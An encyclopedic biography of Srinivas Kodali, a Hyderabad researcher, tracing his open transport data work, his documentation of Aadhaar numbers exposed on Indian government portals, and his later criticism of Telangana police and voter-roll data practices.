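# Srinivas Kodali: the career of an independent researcher on data and digitalisation in India

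## Civil engineering and open transport data, to 2016

Srinivas Kodali is a researcher in Hyderabad, in southern India, who studies how Indian governments collect, link and publish data about people. The Hindu, a national newspaper, describes him as a digital rights and privacy researcher. The India Forum's *Srinivas Kodali* page lists his affiliation as the Free Software Movement of India, a coalition that promotes software users may run, study, change and share. He became known in 2017, when he documented Aadhaar numbers on government websites. Before that, he had worked mostly on buses and traffic.

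Aadhaar, India's national identity system, gives each enrolled resident a 12-digit number tied to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph. A government body, the Unique Identification Authority of India, runs it. Open data is data that its holder publishes for anyone to use and share. Under the Indian government's *Public consultation on Government Open Data Use License* (MyGov, 2016), it must have an open format, so that other people's software can read the file, and an open licence, so that users know what they may lawfully do with it. Open data can include bus timetables, but its principles exclude sensitive personal records, such as a list of named people with their Aadhaar numbers.

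### Early work

Little is publicly recorded about Kodali's education and early employers. In *All posts by Srinivas Kodali*, the archive of his writing for the volunteer community DataMeet, he calls himself "a civil engineer working on intelligent transportation systems" who also writes some code. Transport operators use these systems to track and manage their vehicles. The systems include satellite trackers on buses, electronic ticket machines, scheduling programs, and apps or signs that show passengers arrival times. He also co-founded Open Stats, an open data startup, as he disclosed in *Not Open or Accountable*, an article he wrote for the Indian news site The Wire.

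On 23 December 2013, Kodali wrote to DataMeet's mailing list that he had worked as a developer on real-time traffic information for a couple of years, which puts his start at around 2011. The message survives in a reply by Suvajit, another member. A planning commission working group had recommended spending 85.2 billion rupees on intelligent transport systems, about 2 per cent of its proposed transport spending, and city bus companies were already fitting trackers. Kodali complained that the contractors wrote clauses that let them keep the raw data. He wanted national policies and data standards, but admitted he did not know how to help bring them about. Suvajit agreed that the remedy lay in policy and then in tender contracts, but thought the request premature because few operators had a working system and nobody was yet discussing standards.

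DataMeet's members use open data and argue for its release. There are 1,500 of them, according to data.europa.eu, the European Union's open data portal. When agencies would not publish data, some members collected it themselves. In February 2014 Thejesh GN (2014), in *2200+ BMTC busstop locations*, announced that he had copied the stops and routes of Bangalore's buses from the website of the city's bus company, the Bangalore Metropolitan Transport Corporation (BMTC). Another member replied that he had requested the stop locations under the Right to Information Act, the 2005 law that lets Indians demand public records, and that officials had refused on grounds including trade secrets. Kodali asked for the schedules as well. He was reading the corporation's technical document to work out how to predict arrival times, and suggested collecting the live data in the same way as the stops and routes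 if the corporation would not provide it. He also asked whether transport agencies might release their data through data.gov.in, the national open data portal. One member answered that they would not in the near future.

In June, Kodali (2014) proposed in *Data portals for cities through data.gov.in?* that each Indian city get its own page on the national portal. He pointed out that Delhi already monitored pollution and bus positions in real time. Nisha Thompson of DataMeet liked the idea and suggested lobbying officials in Bangalore first.

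### The transport working group and Bangalore's buses

Kodali and Suvajit both belonged to DataMeet's transport working group. In a post DataMeet published for the group, Suvajit listed the data it wanted from operators: stops, routes, fares and timetables for journey planners; live positions, delays and crowding for passengers at stops; and ticket sales and depot records for city planners to see where people travel. He conceded that demand for any of this data was "remarkably low", even among planners, and the group began drafting a manifesto to raise it.

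Kodali was leading the group by early 2016, according to his biography in *Open Data for Hyderabad* (2016), an event notice from Lamakaan, a Hyderabad cultural centre. He organised the event for 5 March, International Open Data Day, when volunteers around the world meet to build things with public data. He planned a 90-minute discussion on public transport in Hyderabad, covering how residents could use data to understand maps and report civic problems.

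Bangalore's bus corporation announced an intelligent transport system in 2013 and launched it in May 2016, two years late. The corporation, rather than its contractor, held the rights to the data, which was one of the things Kodali had asked for in his 2013 message. In early June the working group sent the corporation a list of faults, suggested remedies and questions about the project. Kodali reported that summer that the group had also asked to take part in the official evaluation and monitoring of the system, and had requested a public consultation on the data-sharing policy that the corporation had promised. To save money, the group recommended OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain, over services such as Google Maps.

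The group's main technical request was for open transport standards such as GTFS, the General Transit Feed Specification. Static GTFS, the basic form, is a set of linked tables. One lists every stop with its coordinates and an identifier, another lists the routes, and others record each trip as a sequence of stops with times. A journey planner can find the stops near a starting point and a destination, then search the tables for trips that connect them. Because the layout is the same everywhere, a program written for another city can read Bangalore's data without being rebuilt. It can also search bus and metro timetables together if both are in this format.

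Volunteers could assemble something similar by copying web pages, but only roughly. Thejesh GN had collected some 2,200 stops, and Suvajit guessed that the city had around 4,000. Copied timetables also couldn't show what the buses did on the road. Kodali wanted the satellite data for this purpose. Members could use it to study traffic and to detect reckless driving, skipped stops and missing trips. Commuters could then check the service against its schedule, which a bus company has some reason to welcome less than a journey planner.

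The corporation did not open as much of its data as the group had hoped. In October 2017 its sharing policy was still awaiting government approval. *Big Data and Urban Transportation in India*, a University of Manchester case study of the system, found that the system had moved power from labour to management and that wider public transparency still depended on opening the data fully. In *BMTC is inviting suggestions for new routes*, Kodali (2017) offered DataMeet's members an old collection of his code for reading the corporation's live bus positions. Even in 2026, MobilityData's *Bangalore Metropolitan Transport Corporation (BMTC)* entry in an international catalogue of timetable files carries the label "community feed".

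The metro in Kochi, Kerala, became the first Indian transit agency to publish a static GTFS file as open data. The DataMeet volunteer who wrote the conversion program thanked Kodali in a DataMeet post for making connections and for "lots of guiding".

### Telangana's open data policy

DataMeet had an easier time with the government of Telangana, the state whose capital is Hyderabad. DataMeet members began talking to officials there in December 2015, and the state's director for digital media spoke at the group's Open Data Camp in Delhi that year. The state published a draft of its open data policy for comment, and Sinha and Chattapadhyay wrote a detailed response for the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), the research organisation which published Kodali's Aadhaar report in 2017.

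The final policy came out in September 2016, alongside others on cybersecurity, data centres and data analytics. The Government of Telangana says the state was the second in India to adopt an open data policy. Departments were to publish data under an open licence, in a form that both people and machines could read. Each was to keep an inventory of its data and a "negative list" of data it had to withhold.

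Kodali welcomed the policy as a major boost for open data in India and wrote that DataMeet would help carry it out through guidelines and community building. He did not say which of the group's suggestions the state had accepted, so DataMeet's influence on the text is hard to judge. The policy did produce transport data. According to TrafficInfraTech Magazine's *Datasets on transportation by Telengana Government*, the state later released public transport files in GTFS, the format that the working group had asked Bangalore to adopt. Kodali's relations with the state later became less cordial, and in 2024 he wrote a series of articles criticising its police app, which appear on The News Minute's *Srinivas Kodali* page.

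### Personal records released as open data

By then Kodali had already taken part in the Urban Hack, a competition in Bangalore to build software for transport and crime prevention. It was held on 3 and 4 October 2015, according to DNA India's *NASSCOM 10,000 Start-ups launches India’s first Smart City Hackathon* (2015). The bus corporation and the city police supplied data. According to Thompson's account in DataMeet's *To Hack or Not to Hack* (2016), posted on 2 February, Kodali telephoned her shortly after the start to warn that one dataset seemed to violate people's privacy. DataMeet contacted the organisers, who removed it, but a few hundred people had already downloaded it. DataMeet, CIS and the volunteer network Random Hacks of Kindness then wrote to the organisers, the police and the bus corporation about the lapse.

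Kodali later wrote in The Wire that the data were the call records of people the police were possibly investigating. An anonymised case in Responsible Data's *Opening the wrong data* probably describes the same event, although it is dated early 2015. In that account, an officer trying to be helpful put phone records from a terrorism investigation online, including the time, location and parties of each call.

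The next case came nine months later in the Himalayan state of Sikkim. In 2014 Sikkim had adopted India's first state open data policy, which required an online portal for the state's data. DataMeet had advised on the policy and helped with workshops. On 15 July 2016, as emails announcing the portal went round, Abhay Rana alerted DataMeet to sensitive records on it.

In *Sikkim Data Portal and Sensitive Information* (DataMeet, 9 August 2016), Kodali described what Rana had found. Two datasets on schoolchildren and teachers gave each person's name, religion, caste, gender, date of birth, home address, parents' names and any disability. They also gave teachers' marital status. Anyone who opened the files could find out where a disabled child lived. DataMeet alerted the National Informatics Centre, the central government's technology agency, and the chief data officer responsible for the datasets.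 Kodali praised officials for responding quickly. He did not record how many people the files covered or how long they had been online.

Kodali called the release "an unfortunate accident". He blamed carelessness, or officials who did not know what their own datasets contained, and said that DataMeet had seen such cases before. Under both the national and the Sikkim policy, departments were already supposed to restrict sensitive information. The release plainly harmed the people in the files, but Kodali also worried that more incidents could put officials off publishing anything, which he called a threat to "the ecosystem of open data". He named no department that had stopped publishing after a mistake, but the fear was reasonable because open data in India depended heavily on officials' willingness to release it, and DataMeet had spent years persuading them to do so. He asked for better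 guidelines on handling and reporting sensitive data, and invited readers to send DataMeet further examples.

### The draft licence

Two days before the Sikkim post, Kodali had published DataMeet's *Our Comments on Draft Government Open Data License* (2016), which discussed who should be responsible for such mistakes. India had had a national data-sharing policy and a portal since 2012 but no standard licence. A committee under the law secretary, Suresh Chandra, drafted one, and the government took comments from 24 June to 25 July 2016. The Centre for Internet and Society (2016), an ally of DataMeet, sat on the committee and contributed substantially to the draft that DataMeet criticised.

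DataMeet welcomed the idea of a licence but objected that the draft made users liable for accessing sensitive data and excused the department that had released it. Kodali explained in his article for The Wire that section 6 excluded personal information, identity documents and anything the department had no authority to license. Under section 4, the department accepted no liability for errors or for any harm caused by using the data. Under these clauses, a programmer who downloaded the Sikkim school files would have had data that no licence covered, and the department that uploaded them would have had no liability to the programmer. Kodali asked how a user was to know whether a department had authority to release a file.

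He also argued that the refusal of any warranty violated the constitutional right to information. That is less convincing, since a department can disclaim responsibility for errors in a record without denying anyone access to it. The clauses were also less unusual than he suggested, as Britain's Open Government Licence excludes personal data and disclaims liability too. He was more persuasive in arguing that users in India had no proper channel for reporting an exposure to any authority, and that a legal framework was needed to prevent such releases.

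The government made almost no major changes to the text, and Kodali called the consultation a waste of time. His tone towards officials had hardened since the Sikkim post. He now wanted departments held liable, and cited his own case. Anyone who searched the Indian Railways portal could see a request he had made under the Right to Information Act, because the portal was digitising the names and addresses of people who filed such requests. In the same article, he warned that Aadhaar and the Digital India programme were creating interconnected databases open to every kind of mismanagement.

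## Documenting Aadhaar numbers on government websites, 2017 to 2018

On 17 February 2017 Kodali tweeted that he had learned the day before about a website publishing children's Aadhaar numbers, and that "we informed the authorities and brought it down". The site held details of 500,000 to 600,000 children, according to Global Voices' *The World's Largest Biometric Database Is Leaking Indian Citizens' Data* (2017). Others found similar pages. A scholarship website in Kerala had displayed Aadhaar and account numbers for more than a year, and in March a technology worker showed that a single Google search could find spreadsheets of personal data. Twitter users gathered the cases under the hashtag #AadhaarLeaks.

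These finds came one at a time and gave little idea of the total. Kodali tried to estimate it with Amber Sinha, who worked on privacy at CIS. *Information Security Practices of Aadhaar (or lack thereof)* (Sinha and Kodali, 2017), which CIS published on 1 May 2017, described four government portals that showed Aadhaar numbers together with financial details.

### The four portals

Sinha and Kodali were interested in fraud, so they looked for bank details as well as Aadhaar numbers. Welfare departments had both because the government was moving pensions and wages to direct transfers, which use the Aadhaar number to route money to the right account. Departments were adding the number to each beneficiary's record, and online dashboards tracked their progress. A visitor could click from a national or state total down through districts and villages to a list of individual people.

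Two of the portals belonged to the central Ministry of Rural Development. One covered the National Social Assistance Programme, which pays pensions to elderly, widowed and disabled people. The other covered the rural employment scheme, which guarantees rural households at least 100 days of paid work a year. The remaining two belonged to the state of Andhra Pradesh. One carried the state's own payment reports for the employment scheme, and the other covered Chandranna Bima, an insurance scheme for informal workers.

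The employment lists gave workers' job card numbers, Aadhaar numbers, bank or post office account numbers and days worked. The insurance portal had a page for each person, with their caste, mobile number and nominee's name. It hid the first five digits of the Aadhaar number on screen, but the full numbers appeared in some of its web addresses, and visitors could download the underlying databases. The pension portal also masked personal details, but changing "nologin" to "login" in the page's web address removed the mask without a password. A download option on the portal also supplied pensioners' names, account numbers and Aadhaar numbers by area.

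Masking Aadhaar numbers was weak protection because there was no common standard for which digits to hide. Some sites hid the first four digits and others hid the middle ones. Anyone who found the same person in two databases masked differently could use one to fill in the digits hidden in the other.

Sinha and Kodali documented each path from a dashboard to a list of people by taking a screenshot of every page and recording the screen. They noted the address, date and time of each page and whether it showed full Aadhaar numbers. They also copied the websites with HTTrack, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, to judge what search engines could have indexed.

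### What the estimates measure

Sinha and Kodali estimated that the four portals had disclosed 130 to 135 million Aadhaar numbers and about 100 million bank account numbers. They relied on totals that the portals published for these estimates, and wrote that they had taken only enough data to demonstrate the problem.

| Portal | Aadhaar numbers | Linked bank accounts |
|---|---|---|
| National pensions | 15,942,083 | 9,432,605 |
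| National rural employment | 109,641,502 | 82,422,161 |
| Andhra Pradesh rural employment | 11,299,803 | 7,663,596 |
| Chandranna Bima | 20,565,453 registered workers | no total given |

Sinha and Kodali's estimate of Aadhaar numbers is rough, although the figures behind it look exact. They did not show how they added the figures, and no obvious sum falls inside their range. The two national portals come to 125.6 million Aadhaar numbers. Adding the Andhra Pradesh employment portal makes 136.9 million, and adding the insurance scheme as well makes 157.4 million. The estimate of bank accounts is easier to follow, since the three totals in the table add up to 99.5 million.

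The estimate of 130 million may count some people twice, since Andhra Pradesh's rural workers probably appear in the national employment figures as well, and a pensioner may also hold a job card. It also relies on portal totals, which count the numbers stored and could exceed what the public could see. The estimate therefore assumes that the lists Sinha and Kodali did not open were as exposed as those they did. It does not measure how many people's details anyone took. The finding is still not in doubt, because the screenshots establish that the portals published such lists, and the national employment portal alone held more than 100 million numbers. But "up to about 130 million" would be a safer reading than "130 million".

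More than 230 million people received benefits through Aadhaar-linked transfers, and Sinha and Kodali also suggested that the total disclosed could approach that number if other schemes had been as careless. They had not examined those schemes, and they presented this as speculation.

### "Leaks" and "public disclosure"

Early coverage described the disclosures as leaks, as the report itself did. The Wire's *130 Million Aadhaar Numbers Were Made Public, Says New Report* (2017) quoted the report's original sentence on numbers "leaked through these 4 portals". Some news stories also suggested that someone had broken into UIDAI's central biometric database. According to Firstpost's *Aadhaar numbers of 135 mn Indians may have leaked, claims CIS report*, a senior UIDAI official denied any breach of that database. UIDAI's chief executive, Ajay Bhushan Pandey, also denied a breach.

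Sinha and Kodali agreed with Pandey. On 16 May CIS issued an updated version, saying in a clarification that the central database was intact and that the report had never suggested otherwise. CIS also replaced "leaks", used 22 times in the first version, with "public disclosure", because the departments had put the data online deliberately and no access control had failed. PTI's *UIDAI puts posers to CIS over Aadhaar data leak claim* (2017) reported that unnamed "market watchers" saw an apparent flip-flop.

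That is unfair, although the authors had contributed to the confusion. They had already explained in their first version that these were not leaks of confidential data, since the agencies had never treated the data as confidential. Sinha made the same point on Twitter on the day of publication. But Kodali's own tweet that day used the hashtag #aadhaarleaks, and he was still calling such cases leaks in 2018. The correction changed neither the estimates nor the evidence. The authors pointed out in the clarification that the choice of word made no difference to the risk of fraud for a pensioner whose account number was online.

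Who was at fault depended on how the numbers had become public. The departments were victims of a crime if outsiders had broken in, but if they had published the lists themselves, they had broken section 29(4) of the Aadhaar Act, which forbids publishing Aadhaar numbers. Sinha and Kodali also blamed UIDAI, which had pressed other bodies to add Aadhaar numbers to their databases without setting standards for protecting the numbers.

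### The hacking allegation

On 17 May, the day after the correction, UIDAI sent CIS a letter about the pension portal. Singh (2017) described the letter in the Times of India article *Provide hacker details, outfit that claimed data leak told*. UIDAI argued that only someone with authorised login details, or someone who had hacked the site, could have reached the data. It called this a grave offence, mentioned prison terms of up to ten years, and asked CIS to identify the people involved by 30 May. It also asked how much data CIS had downloaded and who CIS had shared it with. PTI reported that UIDAI also asked about the servers holding the data and the computers used to download it, so that it could have them forensically examined.

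Pandey told PTI that UIDAI did not comment on individual matters. Pranesh Prakash, CIS's policy director, told MediaNama, a news site on digital policy, that CIS was waiting for an official copy and would then decide what to do. UIDAI declined to give MediaNama a copy.

CIS had already answered the charge of illegal access in its clarification. India's Information Technology Act punishes people who enter a computer system without the owner's permission. CIS argued that the departments had published the data themselves, that search engines had indexed much of it, and that no username or password protected it. It said UIDAI's reasoning would make it illegal to visit a government website without first asking the owner.

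The argument is strong for the employment portals, where a visitor only had to follow links. It is weaker for the masked pages on the pension portal, since somebody had evidently meant to keep those details from the public and the researchers saw them by altering the web address. But UIDAI's claim that the data was out of reach without a login or a hack doesn't fit the report either, because the portal's download option supplied Aadhaar numbers without any change to the address. UIDAI's question about how much was downloaded was reasonable, as Sinha and Kodali had copied whole websites to study them and did not say how many people's records the copies contained.

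UIDAI also wrote that the exposed numbers posed no real threat because nobody could misuse them without the holder's biometrics. This overlooks the fraud that worried Sinha and Kodali most, in which a caller pretends to be from the victim's bank. The caller needs no biometrics and sounds genuine by reciting the victim's Aadhaar and account numbers. However, Sinha and Kodali did not cite any fraud that investigators had traced to the four portals.

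CIS's account of how it warned the departments is less consistent. In its clarification, CIS says that the researchers documented the portals in March and April and found that some had since masked the data. It says they then notified the remaining departments and UIDAI, checked again, and published only once all the data was offline, by which time no department had replied. But the body of the report, even in the updated version, says only that "a number of" portals had removed the pages by the date of publication, and refers to others that "continue to host sensitive data". Perhaps the researchers wrote that passage before their last check and forgot to revise it. The clarification does not say how many days' notice the departments received.

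### Kodali's position at CIS, and his transport work

Kodali appears to have been an outside contributor to the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS). The title page prints CIS's name under both authors, and the clarification refers to "CIS researchers". However, CIS's page on Amber Sinha identifies Sinha as a senior programme manager, while newspapers consistently described Kodali as independent. The New Indian Express wrote in 2018 that he had co-authored the report "for" CIS. It is unclear whether CIS paid him.

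Kodali was also still working on transport. In *GeoHYD*, Kodali (2017) invited members of the Telangana Open Data Community to a meetup that December, ahead of a two-day urban arts and technology event in Hyderabad. The first phase of the city's metro had just opened, and he wanted to build a trip planner that combined it with city buses and suburban trains and tracked them in real time. Participants would write it in JavaScript with Leaflet, a free tool for web maps. He told beginners that they were welcome and needed only a laptop and a text editor.

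### Two disclosures in Andhra Pradesh

On 24 April 2018 Kodali reported that the Andhra Pradesh State Housing Corporation had put the Aadhaar numbers of 134,193 people online. The list also gave their fathers' names, addresses, mobile numbers, occupations, bank details, caste and religion. Kodali told The News Minute that visitors could download it as a spreadsheet. The site also seemed to let them search for particular groups, according to Scroll's *Government website leaked 1.3 lakh Aadhaar numbers, linked them with caste, religion*.

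This case differed from most of the 2017 disclosures because the data included caste and religion. UIDAI does not record either, and has cited this as a safeguard. Kodali argued that the safeguard fails once other departments attach the same Aadhaar number to their own records, because the number then links a person's caste, religion and bank account. He thought political parties and companies could use such lists to profile people.

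He said he had not hacked the site, and he hid all but the first two digits of the Aadhaar numbers in the screenshot he tweeted. He alerted UIDAI, the state authorities and two central bodies: CERT-In, which responds to computer security incidents, and the National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre. The corporation then masked the 134,193 Aadhaar numbers. The New Indian Express (2018) reported that the private details were gone, but The Hindu found bank account numbers, ration card numbers and caste details of more than 4.49 million people still online.

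The state had opened a cybersecurity operations centre the day before. K. Vijayanand, the state's principal secretary for information technology, told The Hindu that he had ordered an inquiry and that the centre needed another week to settle in.

Two days after his first report, Kodali found a larger list on the state's Benefit Disbursement Portal, which handled wages and pensions. It showed the names, villages, job card numbers and Aadhaar numbers of 8,938,138 workers in the rural employment scheme, out of about 10.2 million beneficiaries. APOnline, a joint venture between the state government and Tata Consultancy Services, ran the site. Kodali emailed APOnline's chief operating officer, UIDAI and the same two central bodies, and the site's administrators began masking the numbers within hours. He told The Hindu that no official had replied to him.

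Officials mostly disclaimed responsibility for the leak. A joint secretary for the employment scheme told The New Indian Express that his department did not maintain the portal and had been very careful since the previous year's "massive leak". An APOnline executive said he was not competent to comment. Kodali had reported the state's employment site in 2017, and in an interview for The Logical Indian's *Another Aadhaar Data Leak From AP Website Reveals Bank Details, Phone Numbers*, he complained that nothing had changed on the ground.

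He blamed this partly on a May 2017 state law on digital services. In a tweet, he claimed that under this law no official was responsible for the data's security. He was more careful when he told The News Minute that some provisions could absolve officials but that citizens could still go to court.

The central government responded in August, after Sanjay Singh, a member of the upper house of parliament, asked whether the housing corporation's data had leaked and what the government had done about it. In the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Leakage of Aadhaar Data and Bank Details of Andhra Pradesh Housing Corporation* (2018), the junior minister, S. S. Ahluwalia, replied that no data had leaked from UIDAI's database, so the question of action did not arise. The reply was accurate, but Singh had asked about the housing corporation's data. Like UIDAI's denials in 2017,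 the reply left the people on the corporation's list without an answer.

### A channel for reporting flaws

In a 2018 article for the Indian news site Scroll, Kodali repeated his 2016 complaint about the lack of a reporting channel, this time in relation to Aadhaar. He argued that UIDAI should publish a policy on how to report security flaws and ideally run a bug bounty, a scheme that pays researchers who find flaws and report them privately.

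Kodali acknowledged that CERT-In and the infrastructure protection centre already accepted reports of security flaws. But UIDAI, as the custodian of Aadhaar, would have to respond first, and people could reach it only through a call centre or Twitter messages. Neither was secure, and Twitter could read the messages. Pandey had promised a safe and legal reporting mechanism in 2017, but months later it still did not exist. In the meantime, Kodali wrote, foreign researchers were publishing flaws before anyone had fixed them, which exposed more people's data.

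Researchers in India also risked prosecution. Global Voices' *Is India's Aadhaar System an Instrument for Surveillance* (2017) reported that UIDAI accused Sameer Kochhar, the head of a think tank, of breaking the Aadhaar Act after he posted a video in February 2017 on how to hack Aadhaar. The letter to CIS followed three months later. The two cases gave researchers good reason to keep quiet or publish anonymously, which is the best argument for Kodali's proposal.

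His own finds support a bug bounty less directly. In Andhra Pradesh he got the Aadhaar numbers masked within hours by email, without any special channel, but he received no acknowledgement or any sign that the departments would stop publishing such lists. A bug bounty deals with technical mistakes, and he told MediaNama that the employment list was "the government itself putting out data", not a hack or breach. Preventing that would take rules on what departments may publish and someone to enforce them.

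UIDAI has since adopted part of the idea. Its *Bug Bounty Circular* (2022) invited applications for a programme whose participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. UIDAI planned to choose at most 20 people, according to Firstpost's *'Bug bounty programme'*. One way to qualify was to rank in the top 100 on a commercial bug-hunting site, and the circular mentioned no payment, as Inc42 noted in *UIDAI Invites Top Hackers To Expose Vulnerabilities In Aadhaar’s Security System*. In March 2026 UIDAI (2026) launched what it called its first structured bug bounty, which suggests that the earlier plan had achieved little. The new programme pays more for more serious flaws.

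It is still narrower than what Kodali asked for. UIDAI again selected a panel of 20 researchers, and it named only its own systems for testing, including its website, the myAadhaar portal and an app that reads secure QR codes. The announcement gives outsiders no way to report Aadhaar numbers they come across on other departments' websites, which is where Kodali made all his finds in 2017 and 2018.

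## Digital-rights work, journalism and present role, 2019 to 2026

After 2018, Kodali wrote less about personal data that departments had put online and more about how they used the records they did not publish. Most of his examples came from Telangana, especially its police. He also challenged the authorities directly with a legal notice, a court petition and a formal complaint.

### The Free Software Movement of India

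The Free Software Movement of India (FSMI) held its founding conference in Bangalore in March 2010, according to its *About Us* page. The Hindu's *National Free Software coalition formed* reported that it started with sixteen regional and sectoral member groups. FSMI promotes free software in schools and research, teaches computer skills to underprivileged people and opposes software patents. Its listed aims do not mention surveillance, but free software is open to inspection, and Kodali has asked for the same access to government software.

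Little is documented about Kodali's link with FSMI. The India Forum called him a researcher with the movement when it released a podcast with him on 9 March 2022. Later that year, the current affairs magazine Frontline called him a "researcher and hacktivist" (someone who uses technical skills for political ends) with FSMI. Neither publication says when he joined or whether FSMI paid him, and the movement's page names a president and a general secretary but not Kodali. His later biographies do not mention FSMI, so it is unclear whether he still works with it.

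### Surveillance as routine government

Frontline interviewed Kodali after Peiter Zatko, a former Twitter executive, alleged that the Indian government had forced the company to hire its agents and give them access to user data. Kodali said that "spycraft" was becoming part of statecraft. He contrasted this with Pegasus, spyware that targets specific individuals. He argued that the state now wanted a profile of everyone and was building it through everyday administration.

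He also suggested why the government would want agents at Twitter. Protests against a proposed national register of citizens had no obvious leaders, and the government could tap phone calls but could not read encrypted messages. An agent inside Twitter could read protesters' direct messages and work out who was organising the protests. The explanation is plausible, but Kodali offered no evidence for it and treated Zatko's allegation as established.

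Aadhaar was central to his account. He said that the internet's founders had built it on anonymity, whereas India was building its digital services on identity. Aadhaar had started with subsidies and spread to payments, health records and voter cards. He expected it eventually to track each person from birth to death, citing government consultations on changing the law on birth and death registration. People would receive a voter card on turning 18 without applying, under what officials called "predictive governance". This would require the state to already hold an up-to-date record of everyone, which Kodali thought would make dissent very difficult.

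Kodali had warned in 2018 that a shared Aadhaar number joins separate departments' records. He now said that at least 80 government databases were linked in this way, though he gave no source for the figure. He compared this with the National Intelligence Grid, which the government planned after the 2008 Mumbai attacks to connect 22 databases.

The technology lawyer Rahul Matthan, who helped the government prepare its privacy law, argued the opposite in an interview with Kavitha Iyer (2023), *Data Breach Is A Fact Of Life In An Increasingly Digital World*. He said that a service using Aadhaar can check whether a number belongs to a given name, but receives only a yes or no and cannot search UIDAI's database for other people. Bank and medical records also stay with the banks and hospitals that created them, so a thief who breaks into one hospital's records does not get another's. Matthan accepted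 that Aadhaar had shut some people out of welfare, but he wanted critics to weigh them against those it had helped, since village elders had sometimes collected other people's rice before Aadhaar existed.

Matthan is right about UIDAI's own database, but Kodali was mostly worried about the copies that other departments hold. UIDAI's ban on searching does not stop a state from building its own searchable database, as Telangana had done. The Reporters' Collective's *Telangana Offered Its Own 360 Degree Citizen Tracking System To Modi Govt* (2020) described an October 2018 letter in which the state's information technology secretary offered to help the central government build a similar system for 1.2 billion residents.

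That offer is awkward for Kodali too, because the proposed system would not have relied on Aadhaar, whose use the Supreme Court had just restricted. If a government can profile people from names, addresses and other details, Aadhaar makes profiling easier but is not essential to it, and limits on Aadhaar alone will not end the practice.

Kodali did not expect a data protection law to end it either. He told Frontline that any such law would protect people from online fraud and commercial exploitation but keep exceptions for national security. Section 17 of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which parliament passed in 2023, does allow the central government to exempt any state body it names on grounds such as security and public order. Matthan saw more progress. He said the officials he worked with had taken privacy much more seriously since 2017, when the Supreme Court recognised it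 as a fundamental right. Kodali complained that nobody enforced the right on any large scale, and he doubted that court orders could fix this without public pressure of the kind that followed the Watergate scandal in the United States.

### Telangana's household survey

Kodali's main example of profiling was the Samagra Kutumba Survey of 2014, in which Telangana sent people door to door to collect information about every household. He told Frontline that the state had shared all the data with the police.

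He returned to the survey around March 2024 in a talk, "Cybernetic Census and The Politics of Numbers in Digital India", at the 14th anniversary of the Lamakaan cultural centre. Cybernetics is the study of how systems control themselves through feedback. An ordinary census counts people, but Kodali argued that a state with linked identity records can also control them. He gave the example of DigiYatra, which admits passengers to Indian airports by facial recognition, and said that whoever runs such a system can decide "if I let you pass or not". DigiYatra is a weaker example of such control than a ration card, because enrolment is officially voluntary. The Hindu reported that he also blamed profiles based on the survey for the deletion of ration cards and voters.

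The claim about ration cards has good independent support. Tapasya, Sambhav and Joshi (2024) found in *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in Telangana* that the state used faulty profiles to decide who was eligible for welfare, and that it knew of the errors but did not correct them. The Election Commission disputes the claim about voters.

Police use of the survey is harder to confirm. Article 14's *Andhra Govt Helps Itself To Citizens’ Data To Design Policy* reported experts' fears that surveys of this kind would lead to profiling, but these fears do not show that the police received the data. The closest evidence is Kodali's own study of a police app, which he said could access all of the state government's databases, though even that would not prove that the databases included the 2014 answers.

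### The Hyderabad police

In October 2021 Kodali sent a legal notice to Anjani Kumar, Hyderabad's police commissioner, with help from the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights organisation. A local newspaper had filmed officers stopping pedestrians, motorcyclists and auto-rickshaw drivers at random and searching their phones for words such as "ganja". According to JURIST's *India city police commissioner receives legal notice over illegal mass-scale searches* (2021), Kodali demanded an end to the searches, disciplinary proceedings against the officers and disclosure of any warrants. He also said the police were choosing poor and marginalised neighbourhoods.

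The notice relied on a ruling by the High Court of neighbouring Karnataka that police need a warrant to search a phone unless they have an investigation under way and record their reasons. Courts in Telangana do not have to follow that ruling, but the police would have struggled to name an investigation that covered random passers-by.

Kodali gave his fullest account of police data in June 2024, after a hacker calling himself Adm1nFr1end advertised stolen Telangana police records on an online forum. The records came from Hawk Eye, an app for the public; the police text message service; and TS-COP, the app that officers use to look up records. The police shut down their online services. The Siasat Daily's *Telangana police data leaked again; sensitive info of cops, citizens sold online* credited Kodali with discovering the leak, but he said the hacker had announced it. Kodali's contribution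 was to explain what the app contained.

TS-COP was not in Google's app store, but copies were available on a website for analysing malicious software. Kodali reported in *How inadequate security checks led to massive data breach in Telangana police* (2024) that the developer, WinC IT Services, had written passwords for other systems directly into the app, where anyone who unpacked a copy could read them. The app also sent them over unencrypted HTTP, so someone watching the network could have read them too. He told Deccan Chronicle, in *Hawkeye App Hacked and Lakhs of People's Data on Sale*, that Hawk Eye also had a built-in password, disguised only with Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse without a key. He said he had warned the police several times.

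An intruder could have got in through these flaws, but they don't establish how this one did. Kodali also found from the code that officers could look up voter data, Aadhaar details, driving licences, ration cards, phone numbers and crime reports from other states. In The South First's *The Telangana Police TS-COP Breach could have been worse* (2024), he added security cameras, mobile tower information and facial recognition systems to this list.

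Some of his conclusions went beyond what the code could show. He wrote that the police kept no logs of who used the system, so an officer could sell someone's data without leaving a trace. But a server normally keeps such logs, and a copy of the phone app cannot show whether this one did. He was more careful about the code's connection to Zebi Chain, a company that supplied hotel check-in data, and described the connection as a pilot project of unknown status. The Siasat Daily's *Telangana TSCOP app collecting hotel visitor data* reported as fact that the app was collecting guests' details, contrary to what the police chief had said.

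Kodali also published the passwords unmasked, reasoning that the police had already taken their services offline. In 2018 he had hidden most of each Aadhaar number in the screenshot he tweeted. Publishing the passwords was riskier than he acknowledged, because he could not know whether the police would change them all before restoring the services, or whether they had used the same ones elsewhere.

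The police chief, Ravi Gupta, called the leak "minor", The South First reported. Kodali also thought the hacker had entered only a few portals. His larger objection was that the police had gathered records on every resident, including people with no criminal history, in such a poorly secured system. Telangana was then investigating its own intelligence officers for spying on politicians, so misuse by the police themselves was also a real danger.

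### Voter rolls

Kodali had been in court over voter data since 2018, when he filed a public interest petition against the Election Commission of India. In 2015 the Commission had tried to clean up the voter rolls and link voter cards to Aadhaar. He alleged that the Commission's software had led to the removal of almost 2.7 million voters in Telangana and 1.9 million in Andhra Pradesh without a hearing. He asked for the source code, a forensic audit and a log of when each voter was deleted.

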